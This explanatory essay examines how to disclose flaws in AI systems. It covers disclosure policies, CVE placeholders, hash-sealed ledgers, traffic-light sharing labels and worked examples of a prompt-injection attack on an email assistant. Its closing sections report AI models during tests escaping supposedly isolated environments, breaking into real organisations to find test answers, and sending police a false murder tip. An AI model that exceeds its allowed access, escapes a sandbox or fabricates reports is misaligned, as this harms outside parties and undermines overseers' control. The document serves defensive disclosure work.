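Transluce calls most other problems behavioural flaws. These include flattery, manipulation, hate speech and bad responses to people in a mental health crisis. It decides case by case whether to publish them and whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to apply it during the waiting period, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public in the meantime. For example, a report that a chatbot encourages users to stop taking their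 medicine gives attackers almost nothing useful but lets users switch to a safer product the same day.

Universal jailbreaks are hard to classify. Transluce gives them as an example of a security vulnerability, but developers can often only make them less likely to work. A jailbreak with no feasible fix would not meet Transluce's definition, even if it were more dangerous than one with a fix.

The broadest of the policy's five exceptions is for information hazards. Transluce may withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as specifics that would help someone make a biological weapon. This is especially likely for models with released weights and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch.

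The lack of a fix can therefore be a reason to publish or to withhold, depending on whether the people at risk can use the information to protect themselves. It is a reason to publish a behavioural flaw immediately, because waiting achieves nothing and users can choose another product. With instructions for a biological weapon, it is a reason to withhold, because the potential victims can't protect themselves by reading about a jailbreak.

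Another exception protects evaluations. Suppose Transluce has 100 inputs that break a model's safeguards. If it gives the developer all 100, the developer might train the model to refuse those exact inputs without fixing the underlying weakness. Transluce can check the repair by keeping 40 of them private and testing the model on those. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute makes a similar case for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators are as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive datasets and insights about jailbreaks, both to prevent misuse and to keep test material out of training data.

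Transluce may also give no warning to a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy protecting researchers from legal action, or that has repeatedly retaliated against them. This protects Transluce and encourages companies to treat researchers better. But it can leave users exposed to an unpatched flaw because of their supplier's policy or conduct, so the exception makes more sense for behavioural flaws than for severe security holes. A coordinator could warn the company without revealing who found the flaw. OpenAI has a milder rule for flaws it finds in other people's software. It may publish if it and the vendor disagree materially about severity or patching.

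The exception for binding agreements applies when a developer gives Transluce special access in return for confidentiality. Transluce promises to follow the spirit of its policy within the limits of the contract, but a strict contract could keep a flaw secret for longer than 60 days. An evaluator can best deal with this by insisting, before signing, on a clause letting it report serious dangers. The remaining exception lets Transluce remove sensitive personal information.

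### What AEF-1 requires

Transluce wrote its policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations of AI systems. Transluce says requirement 5.4 of AEF-1 makes evaluators publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find during those evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of such evaluators, published the standard on 4 December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded the forum and chairs it, so the match between its policy and the standard is not an outside endorsement.

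SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write AEF-1, says it withholds material from its reports if it appears in a reference set of dangerous biological requests, or if specialists in universities, civil society and government advise against publishing it. Developers can identify confidential business information, but they can't remove results for being unfavourable. SecureBio also tells readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions. Databases could easily do the same, and readers need to know whether a record is missing a detail such as a password or the main evidence for its claims.

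Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's employment check covers only whether evaluators currently work for the developer or a competitor. It would miss an evaluator who has a pending job offer from the developer and might therefore be too willing to accept a long embargo.

### Six questions, in order

The following questions combine the arguments above into a procedure for a database editor. None of the sources prescribes them in this form.

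1. Is the detail already public? The editor should ask this about each detail, because a newspaper may have reported an attack without explaining how it worked. If a detail is easy to find, withholding it mostly inconveniences defenders. If the only copy is obscure, the attention hazard is still worth considering.
2. Are attackers exploiting the weakness? If so, users need a warning immediately. The editor may still withhold an exact exploit that would bring in many more attackers.
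3. Can anyone fix it, and by when? A developer who is working on a patch has a good claim to a short period of secrecy. If there will be no patch, the editor should ask whether users can protect themselves in another way.
4. What does the detail add for an attacker? The comparison is between an attacker who has read the record and one who has only the public information. The answer may be different for the title, the mechanism and the exploit.
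5. How severe is the worst plausible use? Stealing one person's shopping list and helping to start an epidemic call for very different amounts of caution.
6. Who needs to know? A detail that is too dangerous for the public may still be essential for the developer, for other companies with the same weakness or for a government laboratory.

Questions of fact come before questions of judgment, so an editor can often settle a simple case by checking the news and asking the developer, without estimating how skilled an attacker might be.

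Severity comes late among the six questions because it doesn't show whether to publish or withhold a record. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that greater potential harm amplifies the effects of disclosure, whether good or bad. A severe flaw needs a more prominent warning if users can avoid it, but stricter secrecy if only attackers can act on it. However, if a record could help someone cause mass deaths, the editor should answer all six questions before publishing anything, even if the first answer seems to settle the matter.

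People often pay too little attention to who needs to know about a flaw. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would route a standard report to everyone affected. Until such a centre exists, the editor or the finder has to route the report, and it should go only to people who can use the information to reduce harm.

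A database should publish records by default. When it withholds one, it should set a review date and name an event that would end the secrecy earlier. Transluce's exception for information hazards includes neither. The review date ensures that someone looks at the record again, and the event lets the database publish once the reason for secrecy is gone, without waiting for the next review. Each withheld detail should have its own date and event, because a database can often publish part of a record much sooner than the rest.

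### Four invented records

Suppose a database receives four reports on 1 February 2027.

| Record | Decision on 1 February | Review date | What ends withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchable bug in a tool for loading AI models | Withhold the whole record | 15 February | A patch, a leak, an attack, or 5 March, whichever comes first |
| Prompt injection that attackers are exploiting | Publish a warning and withhold the exact text | 8 February, then weekly | The developer blocks the attack, the text becomes public, or 2 April arrives |
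| Unpatchable jailbreak that could help with biological weapons | Withhold the method and the model's answers | 3 May, then every three months | For the method, wide publication elsewhere or expert evidence that it gives no meaningful help; for the answers, only the expert evidence |
| Widely reported voice fraud | Publish what the press has reported and withhold one new technical detail | 1 March | The bank fixes its voice check, or the detail becomes public |

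The bug lets an attacker take over a computer by persuading its owner to open a specially prepared model file. The finder told the volunteer maintainers on 4 January, and they expect to release a patch in late February. Nobody has seen an attack. This is the easiest case for withholding, because users will probably have a patch after a short wait. The limit for withholding the record is 5 March, 60 days after the maintainers heard about the bug, following Transluce's rule. If the editor counted from the day the database received the report, users would have to wait another four weeks for a warning.

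The database should publish the affected versions and the fix as soon as the patch is out. Keeping the sample file private for longer would do little to help users, because the patch already reveals the flaw.

In the second report, a calendar assistant follows instructions hidden in meeting invitations and sends private files to strangers. Two companies have already lost documents. The developer learned of the attacks on 1 February and is working on a mitigation. Complete secrecy would mainly protect the attackers who already know the method. Users need the product's name and the advice to stop the assistant from opening invitations automatically. That advice reveals roughly how the attack works, but users don't need the exact text of the hidden instructions.

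The developer may never make the model perfectly reliable, so "fixed" is too strict a condition for ending secrecy. Secrecy can end once the assistant can no longer send files without the user's approval. The 2 April limit again comes from the 60-day rule. If the attack still worked then, the editor would have to decide whether the exact text would help defenders test their systems, or whether the warning already gave them enough information.

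The third report describes a jailbreak that gets several models with released weights to give detailed help in making a pathogen more dangerous. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies of these models, and potential victims couldn't use the method to protect themselves. Publishing it would therefore have very little benefit, and its worst use would be catastrophic. The database should pass the method to the developers and to a government body that can assess the biology, and keep a copy only if it can protect it properly. Deleting the copy is a reasonable alternative.

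This record contains both the method for getting the models to answer and the biological information in their answers. If someone else publishes the method, withholding it achieves little, but that is no reason to release the answers.

The case for secrecy is weaker if attackers can easily remove the models' safeguards by retraining them, because skilled attackers would then gain little from the jailbreak. But some people might be able to copy a prompt and carry out laboratory work without knowing how to retrain a model. Nobody knows how many such people there are, so the editor should consult biologists rather than guess. Even the models' names are sensitive, because attackers could use a public list to choose which ones to download, but companies that run those models need to know that they are affected.

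The fourth report concerns criminals who copied an executive's voice and persuaded employees to transfer money. Newspapers in several countries have explained the trick, so withholding the record would not stop others from using it. A clear record could help other companies train their staff. The database should publish it immediately and leave out the names of the employees who made the transfers.

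However, the submitter has also attached a sound setting, unknown to the newspapers, that gets the copied voice past one bank's automatic identity check. The bank can fix the weakness, and the public record is just as useful without the setting. The editor should therefore treat the setting like an unpatched vulnerability, even though the fraud itself has already been reported.

### Child sexual abuse material

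These questions do not apply to images of child sexual abuse, which do not belong in a record and remain unfit to publish after any patch or review date. A database should block reports containing such images and direct the finder to the authorities, as FLARE-AI does. An editor should not copy the images or send them to other databases.

An editor who doubts that a prompt produces abuse images can't do the usual check of running it, because a successful test might create illegal material. The police or another legally authorised body has to handle the evidence.

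Instructions for producing the images need separate treatment, because a prompt may be legal to possess but very dangerous to publish. Transluce's exception for information hazards covers details that enable people to produce this material. The instructions should go to the developer and the authorities, and the database should not publish them even after a patch, since they may work on other models.

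A database can withhold the images and prompts and still report that a named product produced illegal images, what the company did about it, and whether the product is still available. Parents and regulators need this information. Editors should confirm with the authorities that an early announcement will not interfere with an investigation.

### HAWK and the hidden cryptography findings

Two discoveries in cryptography from 2026 show how much the answer depends on whether anybody uses the affected system. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them.

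HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that would resist attacks by quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how the Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Strength is measured in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so a drop from 128 bits to 64, for example, would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. The discovery took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

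Anthropic was clearly right to publish the attack on HAWK, although the OECD test might suggest withholding it because it was serious and not yet public. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so there were no users to attack and no systems to patch, and the people who most needed the details were the cryptographers deciding whether to trust the design. The severity of the flaw favoured publication, because secrecy would have risked letting the world adopt a weak standard. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

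Before publishing the method, the finder also needs to check whether it breaks a related design already in use and, if it does, consider that design's users.

The other discovery has many more potential victims. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

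Anthropic and OpenAI consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public, but the worst misuse of them would do very severe harm. The remedy is to move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. This takes much longer than an ordinary patch because every organisation has to find and replace the old cryptography in its own systems. The two companies had planned to take several years over their own move and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. There is a strong case for withholding the attack method, because it would help attackers immediately, while most defenders only need to know that they should move.

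*AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) had already warned in September that AI might break the mathematical assumptions behind public-key encryption. The companies' announcement confirmed that there is something to find, and Bostrom notes that simply showing something is possible can encourage others to try it. The announcement was still worth making, because few organisations would speed up an expensive migration without a reason.

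The decision not to name the affected algorithms is harder to judge. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) describes two official notices from 2 December that are difficult to reconcile. In one, the NSA and two other federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while in the other the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. A hospital with a limited budget couldn't tell from either notice which of its systems to replace first. But naming an algorithm would show rival researchers where to look. A reasonable compromise would be to name the algorithms privately to operators of critical systems and give everyone else an order of priority that doesn't identify them.

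The joint statement also has no review date and no event that would end the secrecy. The end of June 2027 would be a natural time for a first review, because both companies expect to have moved their own systems by then. An attack or an independent publication should bring the review forward. The method might be unsafe to publish even after the migration is complete. If the weakness affects message encryption, anyone who has stored old encrypted messages could use the method to read them, because changing the standard protects only new messages.

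Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argues that finders should be careful with discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly while others need time to assess and reduce the danger (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she opposes slowing the research, because cryptography is strong largely as a result of researchers openly trying to break it for decades. If legitimate researchers slow down, adversaries can still make the same discoveries, and defenders will learn about them later. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

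She contrasts the restricted findings with research that Anthropic published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematical structures behind much post-quantum encryption. That research includes a new quantum attack, but using it against today's systems would take computing resources "of astronomical proportions". Publishing it therefore let cryptographers study the attack without giving attackers a practical way to break those systems.

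Her argument also implies that the restricted findings will not stay secret indefinitely. She doubts that anyone can contain mathematical discoveries within one country or a few laboratories, and two companies have already found weaknesses separately, though they have not said whether they found the same ones. One researcher broke HAWK with a model and $100,000, which any large intelligence service could afford. Anthropic and OpenAI should therefore expect somebody else to find what they are hiding, and other organisations should finish moving to the new standards before that happens.

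## What can a database publish while it withholds the details?

Anthropic and OpenAI warned the public about weak cryptography without naming the algorithms or explaining the attacks. A database can likewise publish only part of a record, such as its number, a product name with a date, some advice, or an account of the flaw without the exploit, and give the full details to a few people who promise to keep them secret. Most of these options help users but also help attackers a little.

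### A number with nothing behind it

The smallest placeholder in common use is a reserved CVE identifier. NVD's *Vulnerability Status* explains that an identifier is "RESERVED" when a numbering body or researcher has set it aside but the details are not yet public. The finder, developer and coordinator can use the identifier in private messages to avoid confusing similar bugs.

The public learns almost nothing from a reserved CVE entry. It doesn't name a product, and under the CVE Program's rules the body that reserved the number normally stays anonymous until the vulnerability is public. The National Vulnerability Database leaves out reserved entries, so a security tool that relies on that database can't flag them.

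A reserved number doesn't show that a vulnerability exists. Numbering bodies hold pools of unused numbers, all marked as reserved, according to Jericho (2021) in *The Rundown*. A public vulnerability may also be marked as reserved, because whoever published the details never told MITRE. Jericho's example is CVE-2000-1253, a flaw that let an outsider take complete control of a medical device. The details had been public since at least 2003, but the entry was still marked as reserved in April 2021. The CVE Program calls this "Reserved but Public". Its rules now require a numbering body to publish the record within 72 hours of announcing a vulnerability.

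CVE has no stage between an empty entry and a fairly informative one. A published record must name a product, describe the vulnerability, give its type or cause, and link to another public source. Since August 2026, an organization that assigns CVE numbers may temporarily omit the type, but only if it can't yet determine the type. An editor who wants to warn people about an unpatched flaw in a product without indicating what kind it is has to do so outside CVE.

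### A product's name and a date

Since 29 July 2025, Project Zero has published warnings about vulnerabilities roughly a week after reporting them to the developer, under a trial that Willis (2025) announced. Each warning names the developer and the product and gives the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires, but no severity rating or technical detail.

The aim is to shorten what Willis calls the "upstream patch gap". A chip company may fix its graphics driver in May, but phone owners stay vulnerable until the phone's maker includes the new driver in an update. If the phone maker learns in March that a flaw has been reported, it can start asking the chip company for the fix then.

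Willis denies that the notices help attackers. Google Project Zero's FAQ (2019) had already argued that all complex software contains vulnerabilities, so it is not useful to learn that somebody has reported one in Android's media server. This argument is convincing for a product as large as Android or Windows, but less so for a small component. On 29 October 2026 Project Zero reported two flaws in libhevc, a library for decoding video. An attacker with an AI model may be able to afford a thorough search of one library, and the notice shows which library is worth searching. In the cohttp case, Madhavapeddy's agent needed only a rough idea of where to look and what to look for, and a notice shows roughly where to look.

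Notices can also reveal more together than separately. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, which tracks reports made in 2026, listed 44 open reports on 3 November. Of these, 25 concerned Apple's image codecs, the code that decodes pictures. Having so many reports about the same code suggests that it is a good place to look for more vulnerabilities.

Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the pressure on developers but objected that a notice without a severity rating could cause unnecessary panic, and that Google is not neutral because it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. A reader replied that half the flaws listed at the time were in Google's own products. It also appears from the later figures that Google is not sparing its own products. Apple had 33 of the 44 open reports, but five of the six that had passed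 their deadline without a fix concerned Google's Pixel phones or Android. The oldest had been waiting for 231 days.

It is harder to tell whether the trial has achieved its aim, because the figures do not show whether the notices sped up repairs. By 3 November, developers had dealt with 57 of the reports made in 2026, in a median of 42 days. That median leaves out flaws that are still open, and Project Zero calculated before the trial that developers had already fixed 95.5% of its reports on time.

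The tracker also has a column for the date when the first user's device is known to have received each fix, which would measure the gap that Willis wanted to close. The date is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57. For the other 11, the device received the fix on the day the developer released it, as expected from companies such as Microsoft that update their users directly. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* contains one clear measurement of the gap. Samsung fixed a flaw in its image codecs on 7 October 2025, and the first phone known to have the fix received it three weeks later. Google does not appear to have published a formal evaluation of the trial.

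### Anthropic's sealed ledger

Anthropic's public dashboard does the opposite, showing how severe a flaw is but not which product has it. Its ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Before Anthropic notifies the maintainer, an entry contains only a long code and a date. Afterwards, it also shows its status, the discovery date and any severity ratings. The project's name and the type of bug appear only when the disclosure window closes.

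Knowing that there is a critical bug somewhere in open-source software helps neither attackers nor users. The ledger is useful mainly because outsiders can check whether Anthropic keeps to its own deadlines, as VulnCheck did in June. A list with both the product and the severity would help users much more, but it would also show attackers which products to target first.

The dashboard also publishes totals, which describe the problem without identifying any target. Claude models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, 3,225 of them without this review, so some of those may be false alarms.

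Such totals are easy to misread. On the dashboard, "disclosed" means reported to maintainers, not made public, as a mailing-list post in the archive of Openwall (2026) points out. Between the May launch and November, the share of reported findings with a patch rose from 6% to 12%. Three totals fell between October and November because Anthropic discovered that many of its findings were duplicates.

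Garrity of VulnCheck complained in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that three weeks after the launch the ledger gave details of only 27 findings, although Anthropic had mentioned 88 advisories. The ledger also left out CVE-2026-4747, the one CVE that Anthropic had publicised when it announced the project, though the dashboard now includes it. Garrity also wanted Anthropic to publish the measurements behind its severity ratings, which is reasonable because readers of a sealed entry have little else to judge it by.

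### How a hash proves that a finding existed

The long code in each entry is a cryptographic hash, computed from a piece of text. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the hash, or to find a second text that matches it. A finder can therefore publish a hash in March and the text in June, and anyone can confirm that the text has not changed.

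Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Anthropic puts the finding into a structured file, with the project, the location of the bug, a description and the steps to reproduce it. The file includes a hash of the proof of concept rather than the proof of concept itself.
2. It sorts the fields and removes unnecessary spaces, so that the same information always produces the same file.
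3. It calculates the file's hash with a standard method called SHA-3-512 and publishes the hash in the ledger.
4. When the disclosure window closes, it publishes the file. Anyone can calculate the hash again and compare it with the one in the ledger.

The date next to the hash is weaker evidence because it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. A reader who wants proof of the date needs an independent copy of the ledger from that time. A matching hash also doesn't show that the finding is correct. A dishonest finder could publish hashes of a thousand guesses and later reveal only the right ones. Anthropic makes this harder by never removing a hash and by marking the entries it withdraws.

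A database would need to add a long random number to a short record before hashing it, and keep that number secret until publication. Otherwise, an attacker could work out the record by trial and error. If it contained only one of 10,000 products and one of 1,000 types of weakness, there would be ten million possibilities, and the attacker could hash them all on an ordinary computer to see which one matched the published hash.

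### Records with parts removed

A redacted record describes the flaw but omits some details, as many CVE records do. Anthropic also has a procedure for hiding a report it has already published. It replaces the report with a page that keeps the hash and the identifiers, and it must remove the original file because that contains the text it wants to hide.

Removing even one sentence from a report changes its hash, so readers can't check a redacted version against the ledger. An editor could solve this by hashing each field separately, with its own random number. The database could then publish the product and the fix in a form readers can check, while withholding the exploit. It should also mark every redaction.

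### Full details for a few people

People who receive the full details need to know who they may share them with. The usual system is the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* from FIRST, an international association of security response teams. It defines four labels and a stricter version of one of them.

| Label | Who may have the information | Example from the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The exact email, on a call with the company's engineers |
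| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The full report, inside the company that supplies the model |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it | Detection rules that a security firm gives its clients |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | A warning to other makers of email assistants |
| TLP:CLEAR | Everyone | The public record |

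"Clients" here means only those who receive cybersecurity services from the organisation. A security firm with a TLP:AMBER report may warn the businesses it protects, but the email assistant's maker needs the source's permission to warn the bookkeeper, who bought an email product. An editor who sends out a restricted report should therefore attach a second, unrestricted text that the company can give to its customers.

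In its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025, CISA invites AI developers and companies that use AI to share information about incidents and vulnerabilities with the agency and its industry partners. The contributor marks the information with a TLP label, which sets how widely CISA and the partners may share it.

A TLP label depends on trust. TLP has no rules for encrypting or storing information, and FIRST does not intend it to affect freedom of information laws. Labels have no expiry date, but the source can add one by writing "TLP:AMBER until 29 April 2027, then TLP:CLEAR". This gives recipients permission in advance, so the editor doesn't have to contact them all again.

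MITRE's incident-sharing scheme also relies on a trusted group, although its members receive anonymised data. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes that model developers tell each other about significant risks and the measures that reduce them. This would suit a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, because every recipient could act on the information.

Google Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties. It has found that sharing under embargo increases the risk of leaks, slows patches and leads to inconsistent decisions about who gets access.

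### Releasing harmful inputs in batches

A TLP label can protect a report while its recipients work on a fix, but some AI flaws have no complete fix. For these, Bieringer and colleagues propose "disclosure datasets". Organisations would collect harmful inputs, such as prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and share them in a batch. Developers could use the batch to strengthen their next models without each building their own collection. Before the release, they could add other protections, such as limits on how people can query a model.

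Bieringer and colleagues don't set a timetable. Suppose a batch closes every 90 days and goes to developers that day and to the public 30 days later. Inputs would stay unpublished for 30 to 120 days, depending on when they arrived, with an average of 75. That is a long time if attackers can find the same inputs themselves, so the organisers would need a way to release urgent warnings early.

They would also need an independent body to hold the collection, remove duplicates and check that the inputs work. That body would have to permanently exclude some inputs, such as those that help with biological weapons. It should keep part of each batch private for testing, as Transluce does with some of its inputs. Old copies of models with released weights would remain a problem.

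Nobody appears to run a regular scheme of this kind. The closest precedent may be a public exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, where more than 2,000 people tried to make eight language models misbehave. The organisers published the results the following year. Some public collections have no waiting period. MITRE describes one on GitHub by a user called Pliny the Prompter, who regularly posts ways to jailbreak the latest models. Developers can learn from such a collection, but attackers get it at the same time.

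### One flaw in four entries

The email assistant example shows how much each kind of entry reveals. In this version, the researcher reports the flaw on 10 March 2027 and the company releases a patch on 30 March. The identifier begins with CVE-1900, a prefix that the CVE Program sets aside for examples.

The placeholder appears on 17 March:

| Line in the entry | What a defender learns | What an attacker learns |
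|---|---|---|
| CVE-1900-0001 | What to search for when there is news | Nothing |
| Product: Example Mail Assistant | Whether they use it | A product worth examining |
| Reported on 10 March; details due by 9 April | When to expect more | How long the flaw may stay open |

The database could add defensive guidance on the same day:

| Line in the entry | What a defender learns | What an attacker learns |
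|---|---|---|
| Switch off automatic sending and approve each reply by hand | How to prevent the theft | The flaw involves outgoing mail |
| Check the sent folder for messages that nobody wrote | Whether someone has already attacked them | Which traces to delete |
| Keep this setting until you have installed the next version | When they can safely change it back | The current version is still vulnerable |

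The redacted record comes out with the patch on 30 March:

| Line in the entry | What a defender learns | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness: the assistant can treat text in incoming mail as a command | Which similar products to check | Most of the method |
| Effect: an outsider can obtain private messages | How urgent the update is | What an attack could gain |
| Affected: versions 4.0 to 4.6; fixed in 4.7 | What to install | Which customers are still vulnerable |
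| Withheld: test results and technical cause; review on 29 April | What is missing and when to look again | Somebody has confirmed that the flaw is real |

The full record follows on 29 April:

| Line in the entry | What a defender learns | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Cause: the model received requests and incoming text together, and could send mail without approval | Where to look for the same mistake in their own product | Where to look in other products |
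| Test: an instruction that the customer could not see made the assistant forward a harmless message in 14 of 20 attempts | How to design a test and how often to repeat it | The attack is fairly reliable |
| Repair: incoming text can no longer trigger an outgoing message | A design to copy | The protection to get around |
| Test email: available privately to developers | Where to get it if they need it | They must write their own |

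Attackers gain the most from the first line of the redacted record, and the full record adds little once they have read that line. This is a good reason to hold back the description of the weakness until there is a patch, and to publish the guidance separately, since users gain the most from its first line.

### Does the advice give the flaw away?

The main objection to defensive guidance is that advice on avoiding a flaw also points attackers to it. The objection is correct in this example, because prompt injection is a well-known weakness of AI assistants and an attacker who reads "switch off automatic sending" would probably think of prompt injection immediately.

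An editor can reveal less by giving broader advice. "Stop using the assistant until the next version" gives an attacker no more information than the placeholder does, but fewer customers will follow it because they would lose the whole product. We can compare broad and precise advice using the earlier model of exposed days, with a warning on day 30 and a patch on day 60. The figures below assume the worst case for precise advice, in which attackers work out the flaw on the day they read it. The shares of customers are invented.

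| Advice on day 30 | Customers who follow it | Exposed days at a rediscovery rate of 0.002 per day | Exposed days at 0.02 per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.5 | 25.1 |
| Stop using the assistant | 10% | 3.2 | 23.3 |
| Switch off automatic sending | 50% | 15.9 | 22.4 |

As before, the precise warning helps only if attackers probably know about the flaw already. The broad advice is better than publishing nothing in both cases, because it protects a few people and reveals nothing about the flaw. Website owners did much the same when they took their sites offline before the PHP patch. This is sensible for a short wait, but few businesses could do without their email assistant for months.

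Guidance can also be too vague to act on. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue recommends "guardrails", which limit what a model can output, and logs that record how people use it. A developer can use these suggestions, but the bookkeeper can't add guardrails to another company's product. "Beware of suspicious emails" would not help either, because the customer can't see the hidden instruction.

Before publishing guidance, an editor could ask whether the bookkeeper would know that it applied to the firm's assistant and could follow it that afternoon. For some AI flaws, no precise advice will pass this test. Bieringer and colleagues warn that reports limited to mitigations may not work for AI, because many of its defences are immature. When no such advice exists, users can protect themselves only by restricting what the system is allowed to do or by no longer using it, and to do either they need at least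 the product's name.

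## What does withholding cost, and how can its abuse be prevented?

If even the name of a flawed product is withheld, customers don't know to choose a safer one. Suppose a third firm is shopping for an email assistant in April, while the researcher and the company are keeping the flaw secret. It compares prices and features and signs a two-year contract. A rival company may have designed its assistant so that incoming mail can never trigger an outgoing message, but the firm doesn't know that this matters, so the better design doesn't help the rival win the contract.

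Withholding can also leave buyers of AI models unable to tell which ones are vulnerable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple techniques that were already public. A company building a public chatbot on one of the four would want to know whether its model was affected. Developers' own reports are little help, because each developer grades jailbreaks itself, often by unpublished criteria, and one may treat a flaw as an emergency when another would consider it minor.

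### One mistake at two companies

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some of their usual restrictions reduced (OpenAI, 2026). The models escaped from an environment that should have been isolated and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

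The announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the review began on 23 July and that the company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which built the tests, had left a connection open. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

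Some of these intrusions dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed them. If OpenAI had explained the break-in only to Hugging Face, Anthropic would have had much less reason to search its records, and those organisations might still not know about the intrusions.

OpenAI's first notice did not name the software its models had exploited to escape, while the software's maker was still working on a patch. Anthropic didn't need the name, because it only had to know that models under test had reached the internet. This is good evidence that an early, incomplete account can help other developers, but weaker evidence that companies will volunteer such news, since Hugging Face had already made the break-in public.

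On 4 August, OpenAI reported another incident. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Irregular found that OpenAI's models, mistakenly given internet access, had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional company in the test. One of Anthropic's three incidents had happened in almost exactly the same way. Anthropic had not noticed its own incident until July, so secrecy didn't cause the repetition. But if either company had noticed the problem early and kept quiet, the other would have gone on running similar tests.

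### Fast and partly wrong

Anthropic's quick publication also had a drawback. Its July search missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company disclosed in September. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for the search because it wanted to publish quickly and had so many transcripts. It discovered the missing set of transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious.

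Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models arguably had good reason to think that everything they attacked was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

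Outsiders could not easily have caught this mistake in July. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript within a week but held back the others to protect the affected organisations. That was reasonable, but it left readers dependent on the company's interpretation. OpenAI faced similar complaints. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives wanted more details of the Hugging Face break-in, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

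Waiting until September would have given readers a better explanation but left other developers without a warning for six weeks. A database can avoid much of this trade-off by recording the event immediately and labeling the explanation of its cause as the developer's preliminary view. It then needs to update the record, because readers who saw only the July version would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the models.

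### The false murder tip

On 18 July, during an automated test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a tip suggesting that it had seen somebody matching the description nearby, although the page didn't describe a suspect. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

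Secrecy explains only a small part of that delay. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates Anthropic's discovery of the tip to 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police nine days later and the public two days after that. A disclosure rule can't make a company report something it hasn't noticed, so checking the test logs promptly would have shortened the delay far more than publishing faster.

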